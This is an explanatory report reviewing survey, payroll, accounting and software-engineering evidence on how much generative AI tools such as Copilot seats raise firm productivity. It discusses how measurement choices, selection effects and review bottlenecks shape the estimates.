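Payment records show only what firms spend on AI, so researchers have also asked executives and workers about its effects. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives between November 2025 and January 2026. Although 69% of the firms used AI, 89% of executives said it had not affected their firm's productivity over the previous three years, and more than 90% said it had not affected employment. If every firm without AI reported no effect, only about one in six firms using AI (11 ÷ 69) had noticed a change in productivity.

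Yotzov and colleagues' survey ran again in the summer of 2026, with Canada, Mexico and South Africa added. Nearly 9,000 executives took part, and 78% of firms used AI. On average, executives thought AI had added 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the past three years, or about 0.6% in total. The winter survey's average was a total of 0.29% over its own three-year period. The two periods overlap by about two and a half years, so the increase must come mainly from the first half of 2026, the new countries, or executives revising their estimates for the overlapping period.

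### What a three-year look back can miss

The respondents run firms. In the US and the UK, the survey teams phoned executives to confirm their jobs before inviting them to take part, and did not pay them. In paid online surveys of executives, as many as 80% of respondents may be impostors.

Executives estimated AI's effect on the volume of sales per employee only roughly, by choosing one of five options: a rise or fall of more than 5%, a rise or fall of less than 5%, or no effect. The researchers counted a large change as 7.5%, a small one as 2.5% and no effect as zero. The average of 0.29% therefore comes from the 11% of executives who reported a change, and it depends heavily on the 2.5% assumed for small changes. If small rises were closer to 1%, the average would be well under 0.2%.

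The reports of zero effect matter more. A firm that gives seats to a fifth of its staff might gain 0.35%, as in the earlier example, and no executive could distinguish that from normal changes in sales. A report of "no effect" is therefore better read as no effect that the executive could see. If every firm that reported no effect had in fact gained 0.35%, the true average would be 0.60% (0.29 + 0.89 × 0.35), about twice the reported one.

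The three-year period executives were asked about also hides some of the effect. At the start of it, ChatGPT had just come out, and Microsoft did not start selling Copilot to large firms until late 2023. A firm that bought seats in the summer of 2025 had used them for about six months by the winter survey, with much of that spent on training, but its executive still answered about the past three years. Executives may also miss a gain that kept sales from falling. If a firm and its competitors all get faster, each may sell about as much as before, although a firm without AI would have lost customers.

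Other errors could make the estimate too high. An executive who championed the purchase may credit AI with growth that would have happened anyway. The question also covered every kind of AI, including robots and machine learning, while only 41% of firms used language models to write text, so some of the reported gain did not come from assistants. On balance, 0.29% is probably too low for AI as a whole, but it could be too high or too low for assistant subscriptions.

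### What executives expect next

The same executives expected much larger gains over the following three years. In the winter survey, they forecast an average productivity gain of 1.4%, with 2.3% in the US, 1.9% in the UK and 0.9% in both Germany and Australia. By the summer, with the new countries included, the average forecast was 0.6 percentage points a year, or about 1.8% over three years.

Executives who expected a large gain account for most of the 1.4% forecast. About 60% of executives expected no effect, 25% a small gain and 12% a large one ("more than 5%"). Large gains, counted as 7.5% each, contribute 0.9 percentage points (12% × 7.5%) and small ones 0.6, while expected losses subtract a little. If the executives who chose "more than 5%" expected 15% on average, the forecast would be 2.3%.

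Yotzov and colleagues argue that executives are good forecasters because their predictions of their own firms' sales and employment a year ahead have been close to the results. But an executive can correctly predict that sales will grow 4% without knowing how much of that growth is due to AI. Executives' forecasts of AI's effect on employment have also been unstable. In the winter, they expected AI to cut their workforces by 0.7% over three years, while in the summer they expected almost no net change. US employees, who answered the same question in December 2025, expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%, so forecasts seem to depend on a person's position in the firm.

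British executives first made these forecasts in early 2025, when they expected a gain of 1.5% over three years. We can compare that with what they report in early 2028.

### Two measures from finance chiefs

In Baslandze and colleagues' survey of 734 US financial executives, firms with fewer than 500 workers put about 65% of their AI spending into running costs such as subscriptions, services and training, compared with 54% at larger firms. The median smaller firm planned to spend $12,500 on AI in 2026, enough for 34 Copilot seats at $360 each per year. The median larger firm planned to spend $300,000.

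The survey measures productivity in two ways. The stated gain is an executive's direct answer about output per worker. The implied gain is the change in revenue due to AI minus the change in employment. For example, if AI raises a firm's revenue by 2% and cuts its workforce by 1%, revenue per worker rises by about 3%. The table gives the average answers and the implied gain calculated from them.

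| Change due to AI | Smaller firms, 2025 | Larger firms, 2025 | Smaller firms, 2026 (expected) | Larger firms, 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | +0.54% | +1.04% | +1.82% | +1.83% |
| Employment | −0.01% | −0.01% | +0.08% | −0.70% |
| Implied gain | 0.55% | 1.05% | 1.74% | 2.53% |
| Stated gain in output per worker | 1.67% | 2.10% | 2.97% | 3.06% |

Baslandze and colleagues put the implied gain across all firms at 0.6% for 2025 and 1.8% for 2026. Their 2026 figures by firm size are slightly lower than the subtraction gives, perhaps because some executives answered only one of the two questions.

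In 2025 the stated gain was about three times the implied gain at smaller firms and twice the implied gain at larger ones. Baslandze and colleagues attribute the gap to delay, as in the productivity J-curve. The timing fits at firms of both sizes, since the implied gain for 2026 roughly matches the stated gain for 2025. The stated and implied gains are 1.67% and 1.74% at smaller firms, and 2.10% and 2.53% at larger ones. But optimism could produce the same match, since the same executives supplied all the figures.

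The answer bands could also create part of the gap. Baslandze and colleagues counted "1 to 5%" as 3% and "little to no change" as zero. A finance chief who thinks output per worker rose 1.2% and revenue rose 0.8% would choose a different band for each, and the survey would record a gap of three percentage points instead of 0.4. The researchers got similar results with other values for the bands, but no choice of values can recover the exact figures respondents had in mind.

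Another possibility is that the extra output never reaches revenue. In 2025 this looks identical to a delay, and the two can be told apart only later, when any delayed revenue should arrive. Delay probably explains some of the gap, but this survey gives little reason to prefer it to the alternatives.

The wording of the question seems to matter more than any of this. When Yotzov and colleagues asked about sales per employee, US executives put AI's effect at under 0.3% over three years. When Baslandze and colleagues asked about output per worker, US finance chiefs put it at around 2% in a single year. The samples differ, but probably not enough to explain the gap. People asked about output per worker tend to think of tasks they have watched get faster, while those asked about sales per employee think of their firm's accounts. The averages in the finance survey also leave out everyone who answered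 "not sure". If most of those people had seen no effect, the averages are too high.

Finance chiefs reported larger implied gains when their firms were using AI to develop products or reach customers. In 2025, each of these aims was associated with an implied gain about 0.8 percentage points higher, while aiming to cut labour costs made no clear difference. The measure counts only revenue and headcount, so it favours new products almost by definition and may understate the benefits of office assistants, which suppliers mostly sell as a way to save time. If a firm uses AI to spend less on outside lawyers, for example, its profit rises but its implied gain is zero. The measure also ignores spending on AI, although at $357 per employee that is small for most firms.

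### What companies tell investors

Executives have more reason to exaggerate on an earnings call, where a listed company's managers discuss quarterly results with analysts. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) reports that companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity improvements on these calls, even though the effect is unclear in economy-wide data.

Mentions of AI reflect what managers want to talk about, so counting them is likely to overstate AI's effect and, above all, how fast that effect is growing. A company that would have described a cost-cutting plan as "simplification" in 2021 may call it an AI programme in 2026, with the same savings. Managers also have to discuss AI because analysts ask about it, and a manager who mentions a successful pilot doesn't have to mention the three that failed.

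Earnings calls can also leave out real gains, because small private firms don't hold them and a company that has found an advantage may prefer not to tell its competitors. A specific statement, such as the number of hours saved in closing the monthly accounts, is much stronger evidence than a mention of AI, because investors can check the figure against later results and sue if it is false.

Managers' optimism about AI has no measurable link to productivity, according to Mark Ma's Fortune column *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026). This is consistent with executives exaggerating AI's benefits, but a real gain of 1% would also be hard to detect in company data.

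### From hours saved to productivity

Workers are closer to the tasks and report more than executives do, but their use is still uneven. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of US workers and found generative AI in use across many occupations and tasks. In most of those occupations and tasks, however, fewer than half of workers used it, so people doing very similar work often differ in whether they use AI.

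In November 2024, in an earlier round of the same survey, Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming asked users how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without generative AI. People who had used it that week reported an average saving of 5.4% of their hours, or 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. About a quarter of workers were users, so the saving across the whole workforce was:

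share of all hours saved = 0.054 × 0.26 = 1.4%

If people finish 100 hours' worth of work in 98.6 hours and use the 1.4 hours they save equally well, output per hour rises by 1.4% (100 ÷ 98.6). The researchers instead used a standard model of the economy and estimated a gain of 1.1%. By August 2025, the reported saving had grown to 1.6% of all hours, from which they estimated a productivity gain of up to 1.3% since ChatGPT's release.

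The reported savings are at least plausible given how much people use AI. The roughly 3,000 US employees in Yotzov and colleagues' December 2025 survey averaged around 1.8 hours of AI use a week. A saving of 1.6% is 38 minutes in a 40-hour week, so work that took 1.8 hours with AI would have taken about 2.4 hours without it. That is a cut of about a quarter, similar to the one measured among the Boston consultants.

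But the conversion takes workers' estimates at face value and assumes that all the saved time becomes output. Both assumptions push the figure up. In the Microsoft experiment, users overestimated their savings threefold. If these workers did the same, and half of the true saving became output, the productivity gain would be:

1.6% ÷ 3 × 0.5 = 0.27%

Executives in the winter survey reported 0.29%. The close match is a coincidence, since neither the three nor the half comes from these workers. Still, workers could report saving an average of 38 minutes a week while executives see almost no gain, without either group being badly wrong.

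The question also covers only the time needed for the same amount of work, so it leaves out better work and tasks that people would not otherwise have attempted, both of which would raise the figure. But it also leaves out the time a colleague spends reading a longer report or fixing its errors. As an estimate of the effect on output per worker, 1.3% is more likely too high than too low.

Economy-wide data also support this. A gain of 1.3% between late 2022 and August 2025 would be almost half a percentage point a year. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve Board staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI's effect on US productivity growth appears small so far. They attribute the recent pickup mostly to causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

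### The claim that 95% of pilots fail

A far gloomier figure spread in August 2025, when news reports said that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots had brought no return. It comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025) by Aditya Challapally and colleagues at NANDA, an MIT Media Lab project that develops infrastructure for AI agents. In the first half of 2025, they interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects.

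The 5% that succeeded were organisations with a custom or task-specific AI tool, such as a system for processing insurance claims. Challapally and colleagues reported separate figures for general assistants such as ChatGPT and Copilot.

| Share of organisations that | General assistants | Custom or task-specific tools |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated the tool | 80% | 60% |
| Ran a pilot | 50% | 20% |
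| Put it into use successfully | 40% | 5% |

The 95% includes organisations that never ran a pilot. Only 20% piloted a custom tool and 5% succeeded, or one in four of those that piloted one. Journalists have wrongly described the 5% as a share of pilots, but the summary of *The GenAI Divide* makes the same mistake. For general assistants, which firms buy by the seat, four out of five pilots led to regular use.

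Firms can use AI assistants regularly without seeing a return. Challapally and colleagues thought that general assistants mostly helped individuals and did little for profits. They counted a custom tool as a success if users or executives described a marked or lasting effect on productivity or profit. A tool that saved each employee an hour a week could easily fail this test because nobody had measured the saving, and a pilot that began in early 2025 had little time to affect the accounts. Headlines reported that there was no return, rather than no measured return.

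The sample is also too small for such a precise figure. If the percentages come from the 52 interviews, 5% is two or three organisations. Even if the organisations were a random sample, which they weren't, three successes out of 52 could plausibly reflect a true share between 1% and 16%. Challapally and colleagues described the figures as only directionally accurate. They also recommended agents that remember and learn, the sort of system NANDA exists to support, so they had some interest in finding that existing tools fell short.

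The 95% failure rate probably overstates how often AI projects fail to pay off. It does support the narrower claim that few firms had moved a custom AI tool past the pilot stage by early 2025. It provides almost no evidence about whether a $30 seat pays for itself.

In the same work, only about 40% of the companies had bought an official subscription to a language model, but workers at more than 90% regularly used personal AI tools for their jobs. A company counts towards the 90% even if only a few people do this, so the gap overstates how common unofficial use is. Still, the result means that some of the time savings workers report come from tools their employers never bought, and that a new seat may replace an assistant the employee already had.

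## What company accounts and payroll records show

Payroll records and company accounts let researchers study AI's effects without relying on people's guesses about them. Employers report wages to the tax office, and listed companies report revenue to investors, whatever they think of AI. But these records rarely show who uses it. Researchers have to infer that from surveys, annual reports, earnings calls or card payments, and a mistake there can distort the results as much as an executive's bad guess about AI's effects.

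### Danish pay and hours

The most useful payroll evidence comes from Denmark, where the national statistics office can link survey answers to tax records. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The workers came from 11 occupations where chatbots ought to help, such as accounting, customer support, marketing and software. The tax records showed each person's monthly earnings and hours up to December 2024.

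Humlum and Vestergaard estimate that using chatbots at work had an average effect of about zero on both pay and hours, and they rule out average effects larger than 2%. People who had used a chatbot at work did earn more than similar people who hadn't, by about 9% if their employer encouraged chatbots and 4% if it didn't. But the gap was already that large before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and it didn't grow afterwards.

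A researcher without the earlier records might have concluded that chatbots raise pay by as much as 9%. Anyone studying company accounts could make the same mistake, because firms that bought ChatGPT Enterprise already tended to have higher revenue per employee before they bought it.

Many of the Danish users were light users, which could hide an effect. But pay didn't rise for daily users either, or for people who said chatbots saved them more than an hour a day. Nor did it rise where the employer had bought a business chatbot, trained staff and encouraged them to use it, which is the closest case to a firm that buys subscriptions and makes an effort to get them used. In line with the tax records, 97.7% of users said chatbots had not changed their earnings.

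Chatbots could have raised output without a detectable rise in pay. Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, an earlier version of the study, put the average time saving at about 3%. If all the saved time had become extra output and employers had passed the full gain on as pay, pay would have risen by about 3%, and the records rule that out. But employers rarely pass on all of a gain. If workers had received a fifth of the gain, their pay would have risen by 0.6%, too little for the study to detect.

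Recorded hours are also a poor guide to output. A salaried employee who finishes a report early still works the same contracted week, and 85% of users said they put saved time into other tasks. The results are therefore consistent with either a 3% rise in output or no rise. Humlum and Vestergaard couldn't check which was right because their data on company revenue ended in 2022.

The records give clearer evidence on whether employers used chatbots to cut staff. Total employment at workplaces that encouraged chatbots changed by the same amount as elsewhere, again to within 2%. In Denmark, as in the US, jobs for people aged 22 to 25 fell in several of these occupations. Their share of employment fell by about 0.6 percentage points in two years, but Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that firms encouraging chatbots could account for at most 0.14 points of that.

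Chatbots also created work. Around 8% of users reported new tasks at workplaces that didn't promote chatbots, and roughly twice that share did at workplaces that promoted them. About 35% of the new AI-related tasks involved checking the AI's output or making sure people used it properly, and another 26% involved fitting chatbots into existing work. Some teachers who had never used a chatbot had to start looking for AI-written homework. The time spent on these tasks may be a worthwhile investment or a permanent burden, and payroll records can't show which.

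Chatbot users were, however, more likely than non-users to have moved to a new occupation, and the pay of users who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than that of other Danish workers. This gap doesn't establish that chatbots raised their pay, because most of the other workers stayed in the same occupation, and people often change occupation because the new one pays better. Changing occupation may also have led people to use chatbots, as Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge, since someone in an unfamiliar job has more to ask.

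### Revenue per employee

To find out whether firms produce more, researchers need revenue as well as payroll. Three studies from 2026 have it.

Rice and Guerrini (2026), in *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, used a language model to search the earnings calls of more than 13,000 listed firms worldwide for statements that the firm was using AI. Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, did something similar with the annual reports of large US companies. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026), a Bank for International Settlements working paper by Aldasoro and colleagues, combines a survey of European and US firms with their accounts.

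| Study | Firms | What counts as adoption | Productivity of adopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rice and Guerrini | 1,296 listed adopters, each matched to a similar non-adopter | Managers describe using AI on earnings calls in two consecutive quarters | Growth in revenue per employee 1.4 points a year lower before ChatGPT, 1.6 points higher after |
| Yu and colleagues | 510 large US firms, 2016–2025 | A score from 1 to 5, based on the annual report | Revenue per employee about 4% lower in the early stages outside technology, no clear difference in the late ones |
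| Aldasoro and colleagues | Over 12,000 firms in the EU and US | The firm uses AI | Labour productivity 4% higher |

The three results look contradictory, but they measure different things, and none of them measures seats.

#### Listed firms before and after ChatGPT

Rice and Guerrini paired each adopter with a firm of similar size, profits and recent growth in the same broad sector that had never reported sustained AI use. They compared the two firms' growth after the adoption date and found no difference in revenue per employee over the whole period. When they split the results at the end of 2022, when ChatGPT was released, they found that adopters had done worse than their partners before that and better afterwards.

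Rice and Guerrini suggest that this could be a productivity J-curve, with an early dip and the first signs of recovery. The later gain, estimated at 1.6 points a year, is uncertain. Its plausible range runs from slightly below zero to 3.3 points, and with this much noise the study could reliably detect only effects of about 2.4 points or more. The estimate is also rather too large for office seats to explain. An extra 1.6 points of growth a year for three years would leave revenue per employee about 5% higher, while giving every employee a seat in the earlier example produced a one-time productivity gain of 1.75%. If the estimate is right, adopters were probably doing more than handing out assistants.

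Part of the gain came from slower hiring. After ChatGPT, adopters' employment grew 0.7 percentage points a year more slowly than their partners', and this difference was statistically clearer than any change in revenue. AI may have let these firms manage with fewer people. But some may have relabelled job cuts they had already planned, and Rice and Guerrini list unseen restructuring plans among their caveats.

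The J-curve explanation has another weakness. It predicts that the same firms dip and then recover, but in this study the earliest adopters contribute only to the earlier result, and firms that adopted after ChatGPT contribute only to the later one. Some firms in between contribute to both, but much of the change from negative to positive could come from different kinds of company adopting AI. Following only the firms that adopted in, say, 2020 and 2021 would be a fairer test.

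Managers on these calls also mostly describe uses of AI other than office assistants. For example, the freight company XPO's statement that it had used AI to plan how goods move through its network counted as adoption. By the end of 2025, managers discussed only internal uses, such as tools for staff, in about 20% of the calls that mentioned AI use. In most of the rest, they discussed products, or both products and internal uses. A company where everyone uses Copilot would count as a non-adopter if no manager mentioned it on a call.

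#### What annual reports leave out

Yu and colleagues used annual reports because US law punishes companies for making statements in them that mislead investors. A language model scored each report from 1 (no sign of current AI use) to 5 (AI at the core of the business). In 2025, 11% of firms scored 5 and another 10% scored 4. The researchers then compared each firm's revenue per employee across years, adjusting for changes that affected all firms.

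Yu and colleagues found no productivity gain at any level of adoption. Firms outside the technology sector had about 4% lower revenue per employee when they were exploring AI (a score of 2) or had put it into particular products or processes (a score of 3) than when they scored 1. The paper describes the overall result as no association, although these differences are statistically significant. For the top score, the estimate is close to zero, but so few firms outside technology reached it that the true difference could be anywhere from 7% lower to 7% higher.

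The 4% drop in revenue per employee is more likely to come from some firms turning to AI when business is already going badly than from firms having trouble learning to use it. That would make AI look harmful even if it helped. Firms that were exploring AI also had about 6% fewer employees than when they scored 1, so their total revenue must have been nearly 10% lower. Trying out AI can hardly reduce a large company's sales by a tenth.

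The scores are also erratic. Boeing's report earned a 2 in 2018, a 3 in 2019 and a 1 in every year since. The company may have dropped its AI work, but it may just as well have stopped mentioning it. Apple scored 1 in all ten years. The scores have an even more basic problem for firms buying subscriptions. Yu and colleagues set out to measure AI built into business processes and deliberately gave little weight to stand-alone tools, so a firm could give ChatGPT to every employee and still get a low score.

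Profits followed a different pattern. Outside technology, profit margins were nearly 3 percentage points lower when firms had AI in particular products or processes, and almost 13 points higher when they had the top score. This resembles a J-curve, but the 13-point figure rests on very few firms and is far too big to be the effect of AI on ordinary costs at most companies.

In a column for Fortune, Mark Ma writes that he and colleagues studied millions of employee reviews on the job site Glassdoor and found that firms whose employees wrote more favourably about AI tended to be more productive. Comments about AI were much more negative than reviews in general. Ma concludes that fear of losing their jobs makes people less productive with AI, so layoffs made in the name of AI are self-defeating. That could well be true, but people at a thriving company have less reason to fear any new technology,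 which would produce the same correlation.

#### The European estimate

Aldasoro and colleagues deal better with the problem that good firms adopt first. They predicted each European firm's AI use from the adoption rate of similar US firms, rather than simply comparing European adopters with non-adopters. A European firm's good management can't affect how many US firms adopt AI, so it shouldn't distort the result. They estimate that AI raised labour productivity by 4%, with no loss of jobs.

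The method fails if the US adoption rate is related to European productivity for some reason other than AI use. For example, demand might be booming for a certain kind of engineering firm on both continents. The American firms would then have money to spend on AI, and the European firms' sales per employee would rise whether or not they used it. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing very similar firms, but they can't rule it out.

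Even if the 4% estimate is right, it is weak evidence about the effect of seats. Aldasoro and colleagues attribute the gain to capital deepening, meaning each employee had more equipment, software or other capital to work with. With the 30% capital share used earlier, a 13% increase in capital per worker would raise labour productivity by about 4% (0.3 × 13%) without any gain in TFP. A firm that rents seats for $30 a month and buys nothing else adds almost no capital. The gains were also concentrated in medium and large firms, and the study points to software, data and staff training as investments firms need to make alongside AI.

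### Hiring and freelancers

Payment records can confirm that a firm has bought something from an AI supplier. In *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) linked Ramp's payment data for 21,559 US firms to employment histories that the data company Revelio Labs builds from online professional profiles. They counted a firm as an adopter from the first of three consecutive months in which it spent at least $100 on AI.

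The third of adopters that spent the most in those three months averaged $33.67 per employee a month. Over the next two years, their headcount was about 10% higher than that of similar firms that had not yet adopted. The other two-thirds averaged $2.78 and showed no detectable change. Entry-level jobs grew by 12% at the heavy spenders. The growth was statistically clear only in the information sector, which includes software and media companies.

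Kharazian and colleagues conclude that chat subscriptions don't appear to be enough to drive growth, and that firms need coding agents and other advanced tools. But the difference between the spending groups could come from how many people had AI as well as from which products they used. An average of $2.78 per employee would buy a $20 seat for only about one employee in seven, while a firm that gave every employee a $30 seat would spend nearly as much as the average heavy spender. The researchers say that heavy spending went along with advanced tools, but they compared firms by amount spent and don't report separate results for firms that bought only seats.

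Better firms may have adopted first, which is a serious problem for this evidence too. Heavy spenders were small, averaging 27 employees, and were already growing quickly. Kharazian and colleagues address this by comparing them with firms that later became heavy spenders. That is much better than comparing them with firms that never adopted, but it doesn't explain why a firm adopted when it did. A start-up that has just raised $10 million may buy AI tools and spend the next year hiring people it would have hired anyway. Adopters were more than three times as likely as non-adopters to have venture capital backing.

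The researchers also checked whether the heavy spenders and their comparison group had grown similarly before adoption. In three of the 11 months tested, the difference between the groups was larger than chance would normally produce. This is a reason to treat the 10% estimate with caution but not to dismiss it, because the months are not independent of each other. The estimated gain reached about 32% after 18 months. Such a steady rise might come from companies learning to use the tools, or from companies spending money they had raised from investors.

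Headcount growth alone doesn't show whether a firm became more productive. If a firm's revenue rises by 5% while its staff grows by 10%, revenue per employee falls by about 4.5%. Kharazian and colleagues have no revenue figures, so they can't tell whether productivity rose or fell. A firm that becomes more productive may hire more people because it wins customers, or fewer because each employee does more. The studies in this section find no change in employment at Danish workplaces, slower employment growth at listed companies and faster employment growth at Ramp's heavy spenders. Any of these results could accompany higher productivity.

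Ramp's records also show firms replacing some freelancers with AI. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) tracks what firms paid AI suppliers and online freelance marketplaces, such as Upwork and Fiverr, from 2021 to 2025. The firms that relied most on these marketplaces before ChatGPT adopted AI earlier and cut their freelance spending more than other firms did. For each dollar less they spent on freelancers, they spent about three cents more on AI.

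Stevens takes this to imply very large cost savings, but the three cents doesn't include the wages of the employee who now does the work. Suppose a firm stops paying a freelancer $1,000 a month to write product descriptions and spends $30 on AI instead. If an employee paid $50 an hour needs six hours to prompt the model and correct its drafts, the firm saves $670 rather than $970. That would still be an excellent return. But the firm may also have published fewer descriptions or worse ones, and payment records don't measure the number or quality of descriptions.

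As with the lowest-rated agents at Alibaba, chance may explain part of the change. Stevens identified the most exposed firms by the share of their spending that went to freelancers before ChatGPT, and some of them would have been in the middle of an unusually big project. Their faster adoption of AI is harder to explain by chance, so AI probably did replace some freelance work. Even so, three cents on the dollar is a ratio between two bills and doesn't measure productivity. Like spending less on outside lawyers, the saving may raise a firm's profit without changing its revenue per employee.

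### AI built into an online shop

The largest gains come from a product that works very differently from a per-seat subscription. *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure* (Barwick, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studies a big Chinese e-commerce platform that built generative AI into the software sellers use to run their shops. From April 2024, the AI could write titles and produce images and videos for product pages. From July, it could also suggest products and suppliers, compare a shop with its competitors, and help with promotions, customer service and deliveries. After a free month, sellers paid 99 yuan (about $14) a month for the whole shop.

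Among sellers with annual sales below 5 million yuan (roughly $700,000), adoption raised monthly sales by an estimated 51.6%. Nearly all of that came from a 47% rise in orders. Sellers who adopted also changed their listings more often and spent less staff time on each order. The smallest shops gained the most relative to their size.

The study uses records of actual use and sales, so it avoids the guesswork of earnings calls. But sellers chose when to adopt the AI, and a shopkeeper who has just decided to take the business seriously might switch it on, add 50 products and answer customers faster in the same month. Barwick and colleagues matched adopters to similar sellers and got consistent results from a second method that doesn't rely on the seller's own choice in the same way. The estimated effect is about half of all sales, so even a moderate bias would leave a big gain.

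Another possibility is that adopters took customers from other shops. If ten shops share a fixed number of buyers and five get better product pages, those five will sell more without raising the platform's total sales. Barwick and colleagues tested this by looking at whole product categories. In categories where buyers and sellers had struggled most to find a good match, existing shops sold more after the AI arrived, more new shops opened and more new products appeared. This suggests that at least some of the extra sales were new.

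Randomised experiments give smaller figures. *Generative AI and Firm Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of AI in seven customer-facing parts of a large cross-border online retailer during 2023 and 2024. Sales rose by up to 16.3% in some and not at all in others, depending on how much the AI added to what the retailer already did. Prices and the retailer's other inputs were the same with and without AI, so the extra sales were a gain in TFP. The experiments covered a different platform and different uses, so they don't contradict the 51.6%, but random assignment makes them a more reliable guide to how much one such feature can add.

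None of this is evidence that a Copilot seat will raise a firm's sales. A better product page goes straight to customers, some of whom buy, but a report that an analyst improves with Copilot may still have to wait for an editor. A tiny shop may also have had poor photographs and no one to improve them, while a large firm already employs people to do that. The platform charges by the shop, so there are no idle seats, whereas a firm can pay for Copilot seats that no one uses.

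The comparison suggests that the design of an AI product affects its value. The shop software comes with a fixed set of jobs and already has the seller's product, order and customer data, so sellers don't have to think of a use for it or copy their data into a chat window. The platform has also paid for the models and the data work, the kind of investment that Aldasoro and colleagues found firms need alongside AI. A firm that buys seats has to do much of this work itself. This difference may be why the smallest sellers gained most on the Chinese platform, while in Europe the gains went to medium and large firms.

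## Why faster individual work may not raise a team's output

A finished report that waits for an editor has reached a bottleneck, the step that limits how much a whole process can produce. If a step takes a share f of the total time and AI makes it k times faster, then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ k)

When an AI assistant speeds up one step of a process, the other steps still take as long as before, which limits the overall gain. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Suppose drafting takes 30% of the time needed to produce a report, and an assistant makes drafting twice as fast. The report now takes 0.70 + 0.15 = 0.85 of the original time, so the whole process is 1 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 1.18 times as fast, a gain of 18%. Even if drafting took no time, the gain would be only 43% (1 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 1.43).

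This is optimistic for a team, because it assumes that people can spend the time they save on the other steps. Someone who drafts, checks and sends reports alone can do that. But if 49 analysts draft reports and the only editor is already busy all day, faster drafting doesn't increase the number of finished reports until somebody else starts editing.

The formula also assumes that the other steps take no longer than before. If checking grows from 20% of the original time to 30%, because drafts are longer or their errors are harder to spot, the 18% gain shrinks to 5% (1 ÷ (0.50 + 0.15 + 0.30)). If checking grows to 40%, the process takes longer than it did without AI.

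Delays can grow much faster than the workload. In the simplest model of a queue, where drafts arrive at random and vary in how long they take to check:

average days with the editor = 1 ÷ (drafts the editor can check per day − drafts arriving per day)

If an editor can check 10 drafts a day and 8 arrive, each draft takes half a day on average, including the wait. The average rises to a full day if 9 arrive and to two days if 9.5 arrive. *Queue & AI* (2026), which models how faster tasks can slow a workflow, also counts the rework caused by errors the checker misses. It recommends that studies report the full distribution of times, not only the average, because a few very slow cases can delay everything behind them.

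### Code written and software finished

Bottlenecks are easiest to see in software teams because they record almost every step of their work. A programmer saves small changes, called commits, then bundles them into a pull request, which colleagues review before the changes become part of the product.

Chen and Stratton studied about 300 million work events at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026, using records from Jellyfish, a company that sells software for tracking engineering teams. They used difference-in-differences to compare firms that had just adopted AI with firms that hadn't yet. They looked separately at coding assistants, which suggest code as people work, and at agents.

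| Change after the firm adopted the tool | Assistants | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% (not statistically significant) | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% (not statistically significant) | +23% |
| Tasks and projects completed | Small rise, not statistically significant | Small rise, not statistically significant; the data rule out more than 12% |

Engineers wrote much more code with agents, but their firms didn't clearly finish more work. Chen and Stratton attribute this to code review, which took longer and drew more comments after firms adopted agents. Reviewers also sent back a larger share of changes for revision. Assistants increased coding only slightly, so there was less of a gain to lose.

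Some of the increase in pull requests may still have led to more completed work. If completed work really rose by 10%, that is nearly half of the 23% rise in pull requests. Teams might also have taken on bigger tasks, in which case a simple count would understate their output. Chen and Stratton checked for this by predicting how long an engineer would need for each task, and found no change in the average. They can't say whether the finished software was better.

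Chen and Stratton argue that early and late adopters were growing at similar rates, because the time firms take over legal and security checks and pilots has little to do with their growth. That is plausible, although a firm with a backlog of work might rush the checks.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub. It matched each programmer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table gives the changes 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

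| Outcome | Autocomplete (2022) | Agents supervised by the programmer (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases (versions published for users) | +10% | +20% |

The study's headline result is that three generations of tools, including agents that work unsupervised, together led to 180% more commits but only 30% more releases. Eastwood leads with this contrast in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, an article for MIT's business school. The comparison is slightly unfair, because unsupervised agents can't publish releases and so add only to the commit figure. Without them, commits still rise much more than releases, by about 140% compared with about 30%.

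Part of the drop probably comes from how output is measured. Agents tend to write wordier code, so lines of code exaggerate the gain at the top of the table. At the bottom, a count of releases would miss any gain from a team that still publishes a new version every month but puts more into each one. Programmers also often pick up a new tool when a busy spell begins. When Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on Docker, a popular tool without AI, commits rose by 23%. Docker may itself be useful, but some of the AI gain could come from this timing.

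To measure the bottleneck, Demirer and colleagues fitted a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. The fit depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how easily one input can replace the other. Their estimate is 0.25, meaning that extra code is a poor replacement for the people who review and assemble it. A second number, θ, is the percentage by which a stage's output rises when it gets 1% more from the stage before, and they put it at 0.75. If AI supplied unlimited code and nothing else changed, the output of the next stage would grow by a factor of:

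(1 − θ)^(σ ÷ (σ − 1)) = 0.25^(−1/3) = 1.59

So the next stage could gain at most 59%, however good the AI was at writing code, and later stages would gain less. If σ were 0.5, the expression would become 1 ÷ (1 − θ), the same limit as in Amdahl's law. The researchers call their model highly stylised and fitted it only to the autocomplete results. Supervised agents exceeded the model's limit, with 187% more files changed, which suggests that they also help with later stages and that the bottleneck can move as the tools improve.

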